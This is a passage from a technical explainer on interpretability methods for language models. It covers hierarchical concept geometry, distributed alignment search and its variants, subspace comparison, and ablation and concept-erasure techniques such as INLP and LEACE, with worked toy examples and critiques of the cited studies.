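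| Vectors compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Child and parent | 0.72 |
| Parent and the step to its child | about 0 |
| Steps to two siblings | −0.30 |

Shang and colleagues interpret these numbers to mean that sub-categories keep their parent category's representation, while the features that distinguish them develop in a perpendicular subspace. On this interpretation, sub-categories with the same parent point in opposing directions in that subspace, which lets the model tell them apart.

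How much of this is a finding depends on how the centroid for "mammal" was computed. If it pools the members of "dog" and its siblings, the average inner product of zero is automatic, and a family of about four children would give a sibling cosine of −0.30. If it comes from separate examples, neither number is automatic. Errors in the centroid would then shift every sibling's step in the same direction and raise the sibling cosine, which would make −0.30 more impressive.

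With pooling, the informative number is 0.72. If the children all have length 1, the average cosine between a child and the mean of its family equals the length of the mean. Four unrelated children would give 0.5. A value of 0.72 requires an average cosine of about 0.36 between siblings, so they share much more than chance would produce.

### Word co-occurrence produces the same pattern

Even where the pattern is more than arithmetic, it may come from how often words appear near each other in text rather than from anything the model does with categories. Nava and Wyart (2026) derive it this way in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy co-occur more often, after correcting for how common each word is. This excess co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance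 in the hierarchy.

They then consider word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector based on co-occurrence. In the idealised case, the inner product of two word vectors depends only on the number of steps between them in the hierarchy, as some decreasing function $f$. In a small tree where "bird" and "fish" are both one step from "animal" and three from "plant",

$$\text{animal} \cdot (\text{bird} - \text{fish}) = f(1) - f(1) = 0$$

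$$(\text{plant} - \text{animal}) \cdot (\text{bird} - \text{fish}) = f(3) - f(3) - f(1) + f(1) = 0$$

The contrast between the children is perpendicular to both the parent and the contrast between the broad categories. The step from "animal" to "bird" is not, because "animal" here is the vector of a single word and $f(1)$ is smaller than $f(0)$. If the parent is instead the average of "bird" and "fish", both children have the same inner product with it by symmetry. The steps from the parent to the children average to zero, so each step is exactly perpendicular to the parent. Symmetric co-occurrence can therefore explain the small spread as well as the average.

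Nava and Wyart also predict that the directions of largest variance should separate broad branches, such as plants from animals, and directions with less variance should separate finer ones, such as birds from fish. They found this order in word2vec vectors for many small trees sampled from WordNet, and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. They conclude that hierarchical geometry need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

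Word2vec also has these right angles, even though it has no later layers that could read a category and its sub-category separately. Right angles in a language model's middle layers are therefore no evidence that its later layers read the two separately. Co-occurrence explains where the geometry comes from, but not whether it has effects. The geometry of the unembedding vectors must have some effect, since the model uses those vectors to compute its output. For earlier layers, only an intervention can show whether the geometry has an effect.

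### Changing the broad category at the last step

Park and colleagues tested one kind of intervention. They scaled the contrast between two broad categories to length 1, added it to the final state, and calculated the change in the log odds between pairs of words. The ± gives the standard deviation over pairs.

| Contrast added | Change for that contrast | Narrower contrast | Change for the narrower contrast |
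|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, the centroid swap moves the broad contrast a lot and the narrow one hardly at all, as intended. But the narrow average is small because shifts in opposite directions cancel. Going by the standard deviations, a typical pair of one mammal word and one reptile word still shifts by about 1.2, which multiplies or divides the odds between them by more than three.

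The result also isn't independent of the geometry. No layers remain after the final state, so the change in log odds is the inner product of the added vector with the difference between two word vectors, regardless of the text the model has read. Park and colleagues also computed these changes on the same words they had used to estimate the vectors.

### Giving a child a new parent

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) intervened earlier in the computation, so the rest of the model still had to process the changed activations. They changed the activations at the name "Paris" in the prompt "Paris is part of" to try to make the model continue with "Germany" instead of "France".

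They didn't use centroids for this. For each domain and each level of its hierarchy, they approximated the model's own computation, from the child's activation $s$ to the parent's activation $o$ at a later layer, by a linear map $Ws + b$. The matrix $W$ averages the local slopes of that computation over examples. They then ran the map backwards from the parent, averaged over the $N_c$ examples with parent $c$, and scaled the result to length 1:

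$$\tilde v_c = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{n:\, o_n = c} W^\dagger (o_n - b), \qquad v_c = \frac{\tilde v_c}{\lVert \tilde v_c \rVert}$$

To replace parent $c$ with parent $c'$, they changed the activation $h$ at the last token of the child's name, at every layer:

$$h \;\leftarrow\; h + \beta \lVert h \rVert\, (v_{c'} - v_c)$$

An intervention counted as a success if the new parent became more probable than the old one. Sakata and colleagues kept only children whose parent the model could identify in a multiple-choice question, so an intervention that does nothing should score close to zero. This baseline makes the success rates easier to interpret than the *MIB* scores in the previous section.

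The table gives the percentage of successful interventions. The number in brackets is the percentage of children whose parent Sakata and colleagues could identify by comparing the activation with the vectors $v_c$.

| Model | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63 (76) | 14 (69) | 69 (92) | 75 (96) | 65 (90) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 (70) | 12 (53) | 64 (88) | 52 (96) | 53 (75) |
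| Qwen3 8B | 55 (77) | 19 (62) | 46 (92) | 52 (98) | 35 (81) |
| Qwen3 14B | 55 (76) | 12 (58) | 25 (85) | 46 (90) | 12 (80) |

In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the method changed the town of Silvassa's country from India to Japan and Hank Aaron's sport from baseball to soccer, but it failed to change LeBron James's sport from basketball to tennis. There is often a wide gap between how often the vectors identify an item's parent and how often they change it. In Qwen3 14B, they identify an organism's parent 80% of the time but change it only 12% of the time. Sakata and colleagues suggest that this model may not use a linear form to store the information that affects its answer.

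The gap also appeared when they trained the maps on one domain and tested them on another. The vectors often still identified the parent, but far fewer interventions succeeded, and almost none did for some pairs of domains.

One of their baselines comes closer to a centroid swap because it replaces $v_c$ with the average activation of the parent's children. On a larger set of examples from Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline succeeded in 42% of cases for locations but only 5% to 18% in the other four domains, compared with 35% to 67% for the learned maps. One explanation is that a region's mean includes everything its members have in common, whereas the maps pick out what the model uses to get from a child to its parent. The strength $\beta$ could also account for some of the difference if it suited one method better.

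Even with the learned maps, the intervention only loosely replaces the parent's component. It subtracts a fixed amount of $v_c$, regardless of how much the child's activation contains. The residual stream also carries each change forward, so the additions from all the layers accumulate. The success criterion doesn't require the new parent to be the model's top answer, either. "Germany" could beat "France" when both had probabilities near 1% and the model's first choice was something else.

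The larger gap is that neither measure tests the child's other properties. In the terms used earlier, the success rate is a cause score without an isolation score. A model that now places Silvassa in Japan may still represent it as the same town, or it may no longer encode which town it is.

This would be awkward to test on locations, because changing a town's country arguably should change its language too, which is the nested-variable problem again. People would be better. For example, Hank Aaron's nationality and year of birth don't depend on his sport, so the model should still give both correctly after the intervention.

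## How does distributed alignment search look for a topic subspace?

In distributed alignment search (DAS), the researcher decides what output a swap should produce, then trains a subspace until swapping it produces that output. By contrast, researchers compute centroids and category vectors without looking at the model's output, and test their effect on it afterwards. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

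### Training a subspace on the output

For the film and sport texts, the causal model is the toy program from earlier, with its topic and judgement variables. To look for the topic, the researcher picks a base such as "The film was dreadful" and a source such as "The match was superb". When the program runs on the base with the topic taken from the source, it gives "sport" after "Subject:", which is the target output, $y$.

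Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the language model's activations on the two texts at some layer and token. Let $P$ be a matrix with $k$ columns, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to each other. The patched activation is

$$h = h_b + PP^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

The product $P^\top(h_s - h_b)$ gives the difference between the two activations along each column, and multiplying by $P$ turns those numbers back into a vector. The result has the source's coordinates inside the subspace and the base's coordinates everywhere else. The remaining layers then run on $h$ and assign some probability to $y$. Over many pairs, gradient descent adjusts $P$ to minimise

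$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\sum \log p(y \mid h)$$

The language model's own weights stay frozen, so training changes only which directions the experimenter swaps.

A researcher can also train two orthogonal subspaces at once, one for topic and one for judgement. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the remaining space as holding activity irrelevant to the output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for each variable separately, so a search can succeed for topic and fail for judgement.

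Geiger and colleagues show why it helps to train directions instead of swapping individual units. They use another small network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, but its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. It outputs "true" when the units add up to more than 1.8. The input pair (false, true) gives units of −0.34 and 0.94, and (true, true) gives 0.60 and 1.28. Replacing only the first unit of (false, true) with its value from (true, true) gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false", although the hypothesis predicts "true". The network stores the first value of each pair along the direction (0.94, 0.34). Swapping along that direction gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the output changes to "true".

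The researcher doesn't know the rotation in a trained network, so DAS has to find it. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They hypothesized that the network first computes whether each pair matches. DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first hidden layer, while the best groups of individual units they found by search reached 60%.

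### How many dimensions should the subspace have?

The researcher has to choose the subspace's size $k$ between 0, where the patch does nothing, and the length of the activation, where the patch replaces the whole state. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains a separate subspace for each of several sizes, keeps the best, and scores it on pairs held out from training.

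The held-out pairs matter because a larger subspace gives the search more freedom. In the 16-unit first layer of the object-matching network, IIA was 88% with one dimension per variable, 97% with two and 100% with eight. But eight dimensions for each of two variables fill the entire layer, and all three figures come from the training pairs.

Geiger and colleagues tested what this freedom allows by running DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which do the task at chance. DAS couldn't raise IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They take the experiment to confirm that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure, but this interpretation fits the results from the small networks better than those from the large ones. Repeating the search on a randomly initialised copy of the model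 would be sensible for a topic variable with two values and an activation with 4,096 coordinates.

Boundless DAS, from Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, learns the size during training. It learns a full rotation $R$ of the activation, along with boundaries that mark which of the rotated coordinates belong to each variable. If a variable's coordinates lie between boundaries $a$ and $c$, coordinate $i$ gets the weight

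$$M_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - a}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{c - i}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The patch mixes source and base in this proportion:

$$h = R^{-1}\big[(1 - M)\circ R h_b + M \circ R h_s\big]$$

where $\circ$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Suppose the boundaries are 0 and 10. At $\beta = 5$, coordinate 12 gets a weight of 0.37, so it still affects the output, and gradient descent can tell whether moving the boundary outwards would help. At $\beta = 0.5$ its weight is 0.02. Training lowers $\beta$ gradually, and for the final test every weight becomes exactly 0 or 1.

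Wu and colleagues' objective contains only the output loss, with no penalty for the size of the subspace. The subspace that Boundless DAS finds is therefore large enough to produce the output, but a smaller one might do equally well.

Researchers applied distributed alignment search (DAS) to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which had to answer "yes" if a price fell between two bounds and "no" otherwise. They wrote four causal models that all give the right answer on every input. Two of them check the price against one or both bounds, and their interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at the best locations matched or exceeded Alpaca's own accuracy of 85%. The other two, which compute a midpoint or treat the bounds as a single interval, peaked at about 72%. A random rotation scored about 50% for the first two and 60% for the others, so much of the 72% can be reached without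 training the rotation. The experiment is a useful pattern for studying topics because it compares DAS on rival causal models instead of training it only on the favoured one.

### Pairs that confuse topic with judgement

A high IIA doesn't show that DAS has found the topic if another variable could produce the same outputs on the training pairs. Suppose the researcher has only dreadful films and superb matches, and ends each text with "The audience". The model continues with "booed" for every film and "cheered" for every match, so a causal model in which the topic determines the continuation fits the data. DAS can then find a direction that encodes judgement and changes "booed" to "cheered", and the researcher will mislabel it as topic. Adding a superb film and a dreadful match exposes the mistake, because the model continues the film with "cheered" and the match with "booed".

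Asking directly for the topic is safer, but DAS can still find the wrong direction. In the table of six invented points, texts 1 and 3 are negative and about film, while texts 4 and 6 are positive and about sport. The later layers output "sport" when the first coordinate exceeds 5 and "good" when the second exceeds 2. If DAS trains only on "Subject:" and these four texts, the correct direction (1, 0) gives the right answer for every pair that differs in topic, but so does the tilted direction (0.8, 0.6), which mixes topic with judgement.

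| Base and source | Swap along (1, 0) | Swap along (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Text 3 (film, bad), text 4 (sport, good) | (7, 1): sport, bad | (6.5, 3.6): sport, good |
| Text 2 (film, good), text 5 (sport, bad) | (8, 4): sport, good | (3.9, 5.4): film, good |

The tilted direction fails on texts 2 and 5, where the judgement changes in the opposite direction and cancels much of the move. Without such texts, training may favour some tilt. The average difference between the negative film texts and the positive sport texts is (6, 2). Swapping along (1, 0) moves the first coordinate by 6 on average, while swapping along a direction tilted by 9 degrees moves it by 6.16. The tilted direction therefore has the lower loss if the model's confidence in "sport" grows with the first coordinate. With all six texts, the average difference between topics is (6, 0) and this advantage disappears.

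The same problem can arise when researchers interpret a subspace found by DAS. Geiger and colleagues studied BERT on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Their causal model had a variable for whether the first word implies the second, and DAS found a subspace for it with an IIA of 100%. They then ran DAS again inside that subspace to look for the identity of one of the words, and got an IIA of 97% to 98%. They concluded that the subspace held the two words rather than the relation between them. In the object-matching network, DAS found a subspace for "the first pair matches", and a similar search inside it stayed at chance.

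The choice of source sentences leaves another explanation open. The new word was always more general or more specific than the base's first word. If the two words in each source sentence already had the relation that the swap was supposed to produce, a patch that carried only that relation would also produce the expected answer. The published description of the data doesn't make clear whether they did. Testing source sentences in which the new word and the source's own relation predict different answers would distinguish the two explanations.

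### Training on cause and isolation together

The loss so far does not penalise a patch for changing too much. Patching the whole state also changes "film" to "sport". RAVEL introduces multi-task DAS, which adds the benchmark's isolation requirement to the loss. The target output is the source's value when the prompt is about the targeted attribute, and the base's value otherwise. When topic is the targeted attribute, each pair now appears with both "Subject:" and "Verdict:".

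In the table above, this detects the tilted direction on the first pair, because the verdict changes from "bad" to "good". But it protects only the attributes the researcher thinks to ask about. If the film texts are mostly in the past tense and the sport texts in the present, and no question depends on tense, the learned subspace can also encode tense.

*HyperDAS* uses the same targets but trains a second neural network to choose the subspace. This network reads a description such as "the country of a city", together with the language model's activations on base and source. It picks which tokens to patch and outputs a vector $v$ that reflects a fixed set of directions into a new one:

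$$P = \left(I - \frac{2vv^\top}{v^\top v}\right)P_0$$

A reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the new columns are still perpendicular. The subspace had 128 dimensions, out of 4,096 in Llama-3-8B.

The table gives results on RAVEL. The cause and isolation columns average the paper's scores for the five kinds of entity.

| Method | Cause | Isolation | Overall score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
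| Multi-task DAS | 64.4 | 87.4 | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS, one per kind of entity | 72.5 | 96.8 | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, one for all | 72.4 | 91.0 | 80.7 |
| Symmetric HyperDAS, one per kind | 64.1 | 89.8 | 76.9 |
| Symmetric HyperDAS, one for all | 12.0 | 97.6 | 54.8 |

(The 80.7 looks like a mistake, since the individual scores average 81.7.) The last row is close to what a patch with no effect would score.

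The symmetric version trains the second network to pick tokens the same way in the base and the source. Without that constraint, HyperDAS usually read the attribute from the last token of a name in the source and wrote it to the second-last token in the base. If a token stores the attribute, reading and writing should work at the same position. With the constraint, HyperDAS's advantage over multi-task DAS shrinks from nearly 9 points to 1. Much of the improvement may therefore come from finding a good place to steer the model, which is weaker evidence of where the model stores the attribute.

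HyperDAS could also score well on cause and isolation without separating anything. The second network could check whether the base prompt asks about the targeted attribute and patch an effective location only if it does. The HyperDAS paper tries to prevent this by hiding from that network the part of the base prompt that reveals the question. For a study of topic regions, multi-task DAS has the further advantage that it produces one fixed subspace, whereas the HyperDAS subspace can change with every pair of texts.

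### Comparing the learned subspace with the centroids

Centroids also define a subspace, and a small one. With $K$ topics, every difference between two centroids can be written using only the $K - 1$ differences from the first:

$$\mu_i - \mu_j = (\mu_i - \mu_1) - (\mu_j - \mu_1)$$

With $K$ topics, the differences therefore span at most $K - 1$ dimensions, so twenty topics give at most 19. If DAS finds topic information in the same directions, its subspace should line up with this span.

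Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces align. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The next is the smallest such angle between directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on. If the columns of $U$ are an orthonormal basis of the centroid span, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $U^\top P$. For the six points, the centroid span is the line along (1, 0), and the tilted direction (0.8, 0.6) makes an angle of 37 degrees with it.

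The baseline for these angles is the angle to a random subspace. A fixed direction in $d$ dimensions typically has a cosine of about $\sqrt{k/d}$ with a random $k$-dimensional subspace. With $k = 128$ and $d = 4096$, that is 0.18, or 80 degrees. With $k = 2048$, it is 0.71, or 45 degrees, so chance alone would produce an angle that looks like partial agreement.

Close agreement between the two subspaces would be good evidence for the centroid hypothesis, because they come from different information: the centroid subspace from averaging activations by label, and the DAS subspace from training on outputs. Agreement would mean that swapping the directions along which topics differ on average is enough to change the topic answer. The two swaps would still differ, because DAS copies the source's own coordinate while the centroid swap adds the average difference.

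Moderate disagreement is harder to interpret, because DAS should show some even when everything works. Take a subspace with one direction $p$. Suppose the later layers read the topic along a unit vector $w$, and the average difference between source and base is $\delta$. The swap changes what they read by

$$(w \cdot p)(p \cdot \delta)$$

If $w$ and $\delta$ are an angle $\varphi$ apart, and $p$ lies between them at an angle $\alpha$ from $\delta$, this equals

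$$\lVert\delta\rVert \cos\alpha\,\cos(\varphi - \alpha) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert\big[\cos\varphi + \cos(\varphi - 2\alpha)\big]$$

which is largest at $\alpha = \varphi/2$. Training that rewards the largest possible change therefore favours the direction halfway between the centroid difference and the direction the model reads. The 9-degree tilt above is an instance, since (6, 2) lies 18 degrees from (1, 0). If the angle between $w$ and $\delta$ were 60 degrees, DAS would end up 30 degrees from the centroid difference. (A later section discusses what this does to the size of the effect.) Training on isolation shifts the direction again, away from anything that changes the other answers.

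An angle near 90 degrees would be a more serious disagreement. If every direction in $P$ is perpendicular to the centroid span, all topics have the same average coordinates inside the learned subspace. If a swap still reliably changed the topic, it couldn't be working by shifting the mean. The topic might depend on a combination of coordinates, as in the product readout discussed earlier, or $P$ might be fitted to peculiarities of the training pairs. The swap might also work through a direction that the model doesn't normally use (see the section on the subspace illusion).

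A more direct test than measuring angles is to restrict DAS to directions inside the centroid span and compare its IIA on new texts with that of unrestricted DAS. If the restricted version does as well, the centroid differences are enough for the topic answer, whatever the angle. Geiger and colleagues compared their subspaces with groups of individual units, not with centroids. The *MIB* results given earlier compare DAS with MFA only by score, and two methods can reach the same score through different directions.

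### Swaps between groups of inputs

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of swap on inputs grouped by how common their words are in the training text, rather than by topic. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, sequences in which five words recur after a gap. The models had to predict the word that followed those five the first time. All words in a sequence came from the same frequency band.

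They first replaced the whole activation at the last token with one from another sequence, and checked whether the model then predicted the other sequence's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time. The rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between pairs of sequences from the same band and pairs from different bands.

Makou and colleagues conclude that the models' internal states are interchangeable across frequency bands. This is reasonable for the states they swapped, but those come from late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model and 21 of 24 in another, where the last token's activation largely encodes the next word. Copying that activation would transfer the answer even if the model computed answers for rare and common words quite differently. The same comparison would be worth making for topics, by swapping offsets at an earlier layer. If offsets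 from sport texts worked as well in film texts as offsets from other film texts, the later layers would seem to use offsets in the same way with either topic's centroid.

They then used Boundless DAS to find what distinguishes the bands, which gave subspaces of 12 to 32 dimensions, or 0.6% to 6.3% of the activation's dimensions. Each search compared two bands, whose centroids differ along a single line. The extra dimensions could mean that the bands differ in more than their means, or only that training didn't shrink the subspace as far as possible. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because training didn't penalize larger subspaces.

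The IIA for these subspaces was 100% in every model, including the smallest, where whole-state patches at the same layer scored 47%. The two scores presumably measure different predictions, and they are not enough to conclude that a dozen dimensions hold everything about a group.

### Finding subspaces without a causal model

A researcher can also look for subspaces without specifying in advance what they should hold. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) does this with neighbour distance minimisation. Like Boundless DAS, the method rotates the activation and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. Training adjusts the rotation to reduce the distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour within each block. The loss does not depend on the model's output.

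The method relies on the idea that a variable has only one value at a time. Suppose topic shifts an activation by ±3 along one direction and judgement shifts it by ±1 along a perpendicular one. If each block lines up with one of these directions, the activations form two clumps in each block. If the blocks are rotated by 45 degrees, each mixes topic and judgement, and the activations form four clumps, at ±1.4 and ±2.8. The same texts are now spread over twice as many clumps, so the nearest neighbour is usually farther away.

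Huang and Hahn choose the block sizes by starting with many small blocks and estimating the mutual information between them, which measures how much one block reveals about another. They merge pairs whose mutual information exceeds a threshold and continue training until no such pair remains. In artificial data with known groups of features, the blocks nearly matched the groups.

They tested their method on the language model GPT-2 small, using five pieces of information that earlier work had located there, such as the previous word, the name of a sentence's subject and the last two digits of a year. They patched one block at a time and measured how unevenly the effect was spread across blocks with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all blocks have equal effects and approaches 1 if a single block out of many has all of it. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative,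 which grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder, and 0.21 for random blocks. For the subject's name, however, the raw effect was more concentrated in the autoencoder's blocks, which scored 0.74 against 0.50 for their method.

The training doesn't use a hypothesis about topic, so it can't fit the blocks to one. A block that changed only the topic answer would therefore be stronger evidence than a DAS subspace with the same scores. But the Gini coefficient only measures whether an effect is concentrated, so a block can score well even if it also carries several other variables. Finding a topic block would still require the cause and isolation tests described earlier.

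Topic may also fit the method's assumption less well than the variables in these tests, such as the previous word, which has only one value. A review of a boxing film is about both film and sport.

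## What does removing a topic direction show?

A swap can show that changing part of an activation is enough to change the answer, but not that the model needs that part. Suppose a model stores the topic in two places and answers "sport" if either one holds "sport". Changing one place to "sport" in a film text then changes the answer, but erasing one place in a sport text doesn't, because the other still holds "sport". If the model instead answers "sport" only when both places hold it, changing one place in a film text doesn't change the answer, but erasing one in a sport text does.

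An ablation removes a component to test whether the model needs it. Researchers therefore run ablations alongside swaps, and the two can disagree.

### Three ways to remove a direction

Let $v$ be a unit vector along the suspected topic direction, $m$ the overall mean, and $\tilde x$ the activation on another text chosen at random. The last column uses text 3, at (3, 1), from the table of six invented points, with $v = (1, 0)$.

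| Ablation | Formula | Text 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Projection to zero | $x - (v \cdot x)\,v$ | (0, 1) |
| Replacement by the mean | $x - \big(v \cdot (x - m)\big)\,v$ | (5, 1) |
| Resampling | $x + \big(v \cdot (\tilde x - x)\big)\,v$ | (8, 1), if $\tilde x$ is text 5 |

All three change the coordinate along $v$ and leave the rest of the activation alone. Resampling is a one-dimensional swap with a random source.

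In the example, the later layers output "sport" when the first coordinate exceeds 5. Projecting to zero sets every text's first coordinate to 0, so the output is always "film". Zero lies further from sport than any real film text does, so it is not a neutral value here. Replacing the coordinate with its mean puts every text on the boundary between the topics, where no real text lies. Resampling uses only coordinates that real texts have. Averaged over all six possible sources, the topic output after resampling is correct half the time, which is chance level, but a single run can leave the topic unchanged by luck.

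### Why the overall mean has to come off first

The film centroid is (2, 2), and the centred direction is (2, 2) − (5, 2) = (−3, 0). The next table compares projecting out the centroid direction with setting the coordinate along the centred direction to its mean.

| Text | Original | Raw film centroid projected out | Centred direction set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (film, bad) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (5, 1) |
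| 2 (film, good) | (2, 4) | (−1, 1) | (5, 4) |
| 3 (film, bad) | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (5, 1) |
| 4 (sport, good) | (7, 3) | (2, −2) | (5, 3) |
| 5 (sport, bad) | (8, 0) | (4, −4) | (5, 0) |
| 6 (sport, good) | (9, 3) | (3, −3) | (5, 3) |

Projecting out the raw centroid leaves the second coordinate below 2 in every case, so every verdict becomes "bad", but the first coordinate still separates film (at most 1) from sport (at least 2). This is nearly the opposite of what the experimenter wanted. Projecting out the centred direction instead removes the difference between the topic averages and leaves every verdict unchanged.

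The problem is worse in real models, where the component common to all texts is large. Suppose it has length 100, and the film and sport centroids are at (−3, 100) and (3, 100). Projecting out the raw film centroid moves the film average to (0, 0) and the sport average to about (6.0, 0.2). This removes nearly all of the common component, but the topics are still about 6 apart.

### Removing everything a linear probe can read

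A topic may be readable along several directions, so removing one may not be enough. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove these directions. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the topic, projects the activations onto the classifier's nullspace (the space of directions that don't affect its predictions), and trains a new classifier on what remains. These steps repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common topic.

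INLP can remove more than it needs to. In the six points, the classifier with the widest margin between film and sport uses the direction (3, 1), which is 18 degrees from the difference between the centroids. After the first projection, the topic averages are still 1.9 apart along the only direction left. A second round removes that direction too, including the information about the judgement.

*LEACE* (2023) avoids the repeated rounds. It proves that, for convex losses such as cross-entropy, linear classifiers can achieve no lower loss than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean. Making the topic centroids equal is therefore enough to keep linear probes from detecting topic.

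The differences between $K$ centroids span at most $K - 1$ dimensions, as the previous section explained, so erasing $K$ topics takes at most $K - 1$ directions. Fewer are enough if the differences span fewer dimensions. For example, three topics whose centroids lie on one line need only one direction.

Many edits make the centroids equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least on average. It centres the activations, whitens them so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out the whitened centroid differences, and reverses the whitening. For two topics with centroid difference $\delta$ and overall covariance $\Sigma$, this reduces to

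$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - m)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

Every text moves along the line between the centroids, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ determines how far. The two coordinates of the six points are uncorrelated, so LEACE gives exactly the last column of the table above.

*LEACE* compares the two methods by using each to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds and a classifier could still beat guessing the most common tag. INLP damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so a researcher who used only INLP might have concluded that the model relies on part of speech much earlier than it does. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a simpler method, one projection along the difference between two means, hid gender from linear classifiers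 about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the neighbours of unrelated words less.

Neither method prevents a nonlinear classifier from recovering the target information. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so if the model still gives the same topic answer after the erasure, those layers may be using topic information that no linear probe can detect.

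### When topic and judgement go together

Two topics can also have equal centroids but differ among texts with the same judgement. In the last column of the table, both topics have an average second coordinate of 2. But among the positive texts, film is at 4 and sport at 3, and among the negative texts, film is at 1 and sport at 0. So anyone who knows a text's judgement can still tell its topic from this coordinate every time.

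This happens because two of the three sport texts are positive and only one of the film texts is. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict arises whenever a task label and the attribute to be erased are associated. In that case, no edit can hide the attribute from linear readers both overall and within each task group without destroying the linear signal for the task.

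Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, removes the mean differences between topics within each group. The difference between sport and film is (6, −1) among both the positive and the negative texts. Projecting this direction out leaves one coordinate, along (1, 6). Before scaling, the positive texts lie at 25, 26 and 27 and the negative ones at 7, 8 and 9, so the judgement remains intact. Film and sport have the same average within each group, and the topic is still partly predictable only because sport texts are more often positive.

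He and colleagues tested this on image models. In chest X-rays, for example, a chest tube was still detectable after ordinary LEACE among patients with the same diagnosis. In an experiment on topics, an easier way to remove the conflict is to use equal numbers of positive and negative texts on each topic.

### What to measure after the ablation

A successful topic ablation should reduce accuracy after "Subject:" to chance and leave accuracy after "Verdict:" unchanged, for film and for sport separately. The model should also predict unrelated text, such as recipes or computer code, about as well as before. Without the scores for verdicts and unrelated text, an experimenter can't tell a topic direction from one the model needs for everything.

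*Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) masked each of the 2,304 coordinates of a model's activations in turn and averaged the effect over 57 exam subjects. Masking any one of twelve coordinates lowered accuracy by at least 4%, and the largest drop was 14.6%. A researcher who tested one of these twelve only on law questions might mistake it for a coordinate specific to law.

The same problem affects ablations aimed at a domain. *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour* (2025) removed directions for roles linked to particular domains. Accuracy fell in the matching domain and generally in unrelated domains too. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that removing the neurons ranked most important for a domain caused large losses on that domain's tasks, while removing the same number of unimportant neurons caused small losses. This comparison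 shows that the neurons matter, but not that they matter especially for their domain, because each domain's set still includes neurons it shares with other domains.

The usual control for a topic ablation is to remove the same number of random directions. *LEACE* used this control when erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. In LLaMA-7B, the prediction loss was 0.69 bits per byte both without an intervention and with random erasure, and 1.73 with LEACE. In Pythia-6.9B, the loss rose from 0.64 to 0.66 with random erasure and to 3.57 with LEACE.

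The paper concludes that the models rely heavily on part of speech. But Pythia's loss after the erasure is higher than the 2.66 bits it would get by guessing each token from its overall frequency, without using context. Losing part-of-speech information can't by itself make a model worse than that, so the erasure must have caused other damage.

A control that removes random directions misses such damage because those directions carry so little variance. Nineteen random directions out of 4,096 hold about 0.5% of it on average, while the 19 directions that separate twenty topics may hold far more. A stricter control would remove directions that match the topic directions in variance as well as number. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) projected out an axis built from the centroids of emotions. This impaired the reading of sentiment in three models, while removing random directions lowered performance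 by at most 0.88 percentage points. The random directions were matched to the axis in length, but that did not make the control stricter, because a projection depends only on direction.

Redundancy causes the opposite error, where an ablation misses a component the model uses. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studied how a model's answer to one question influences its next answer. In 19 instruction-tuned models, removing one direction at every position across a band of layers left −0.03 to 0.15 of this influence. Removing it only at the answer token left 0.16 to 0.88, because part of the information had already reached later positions. Topic should be at least as hard to remove from one place, since several words in a text usually indicate it.

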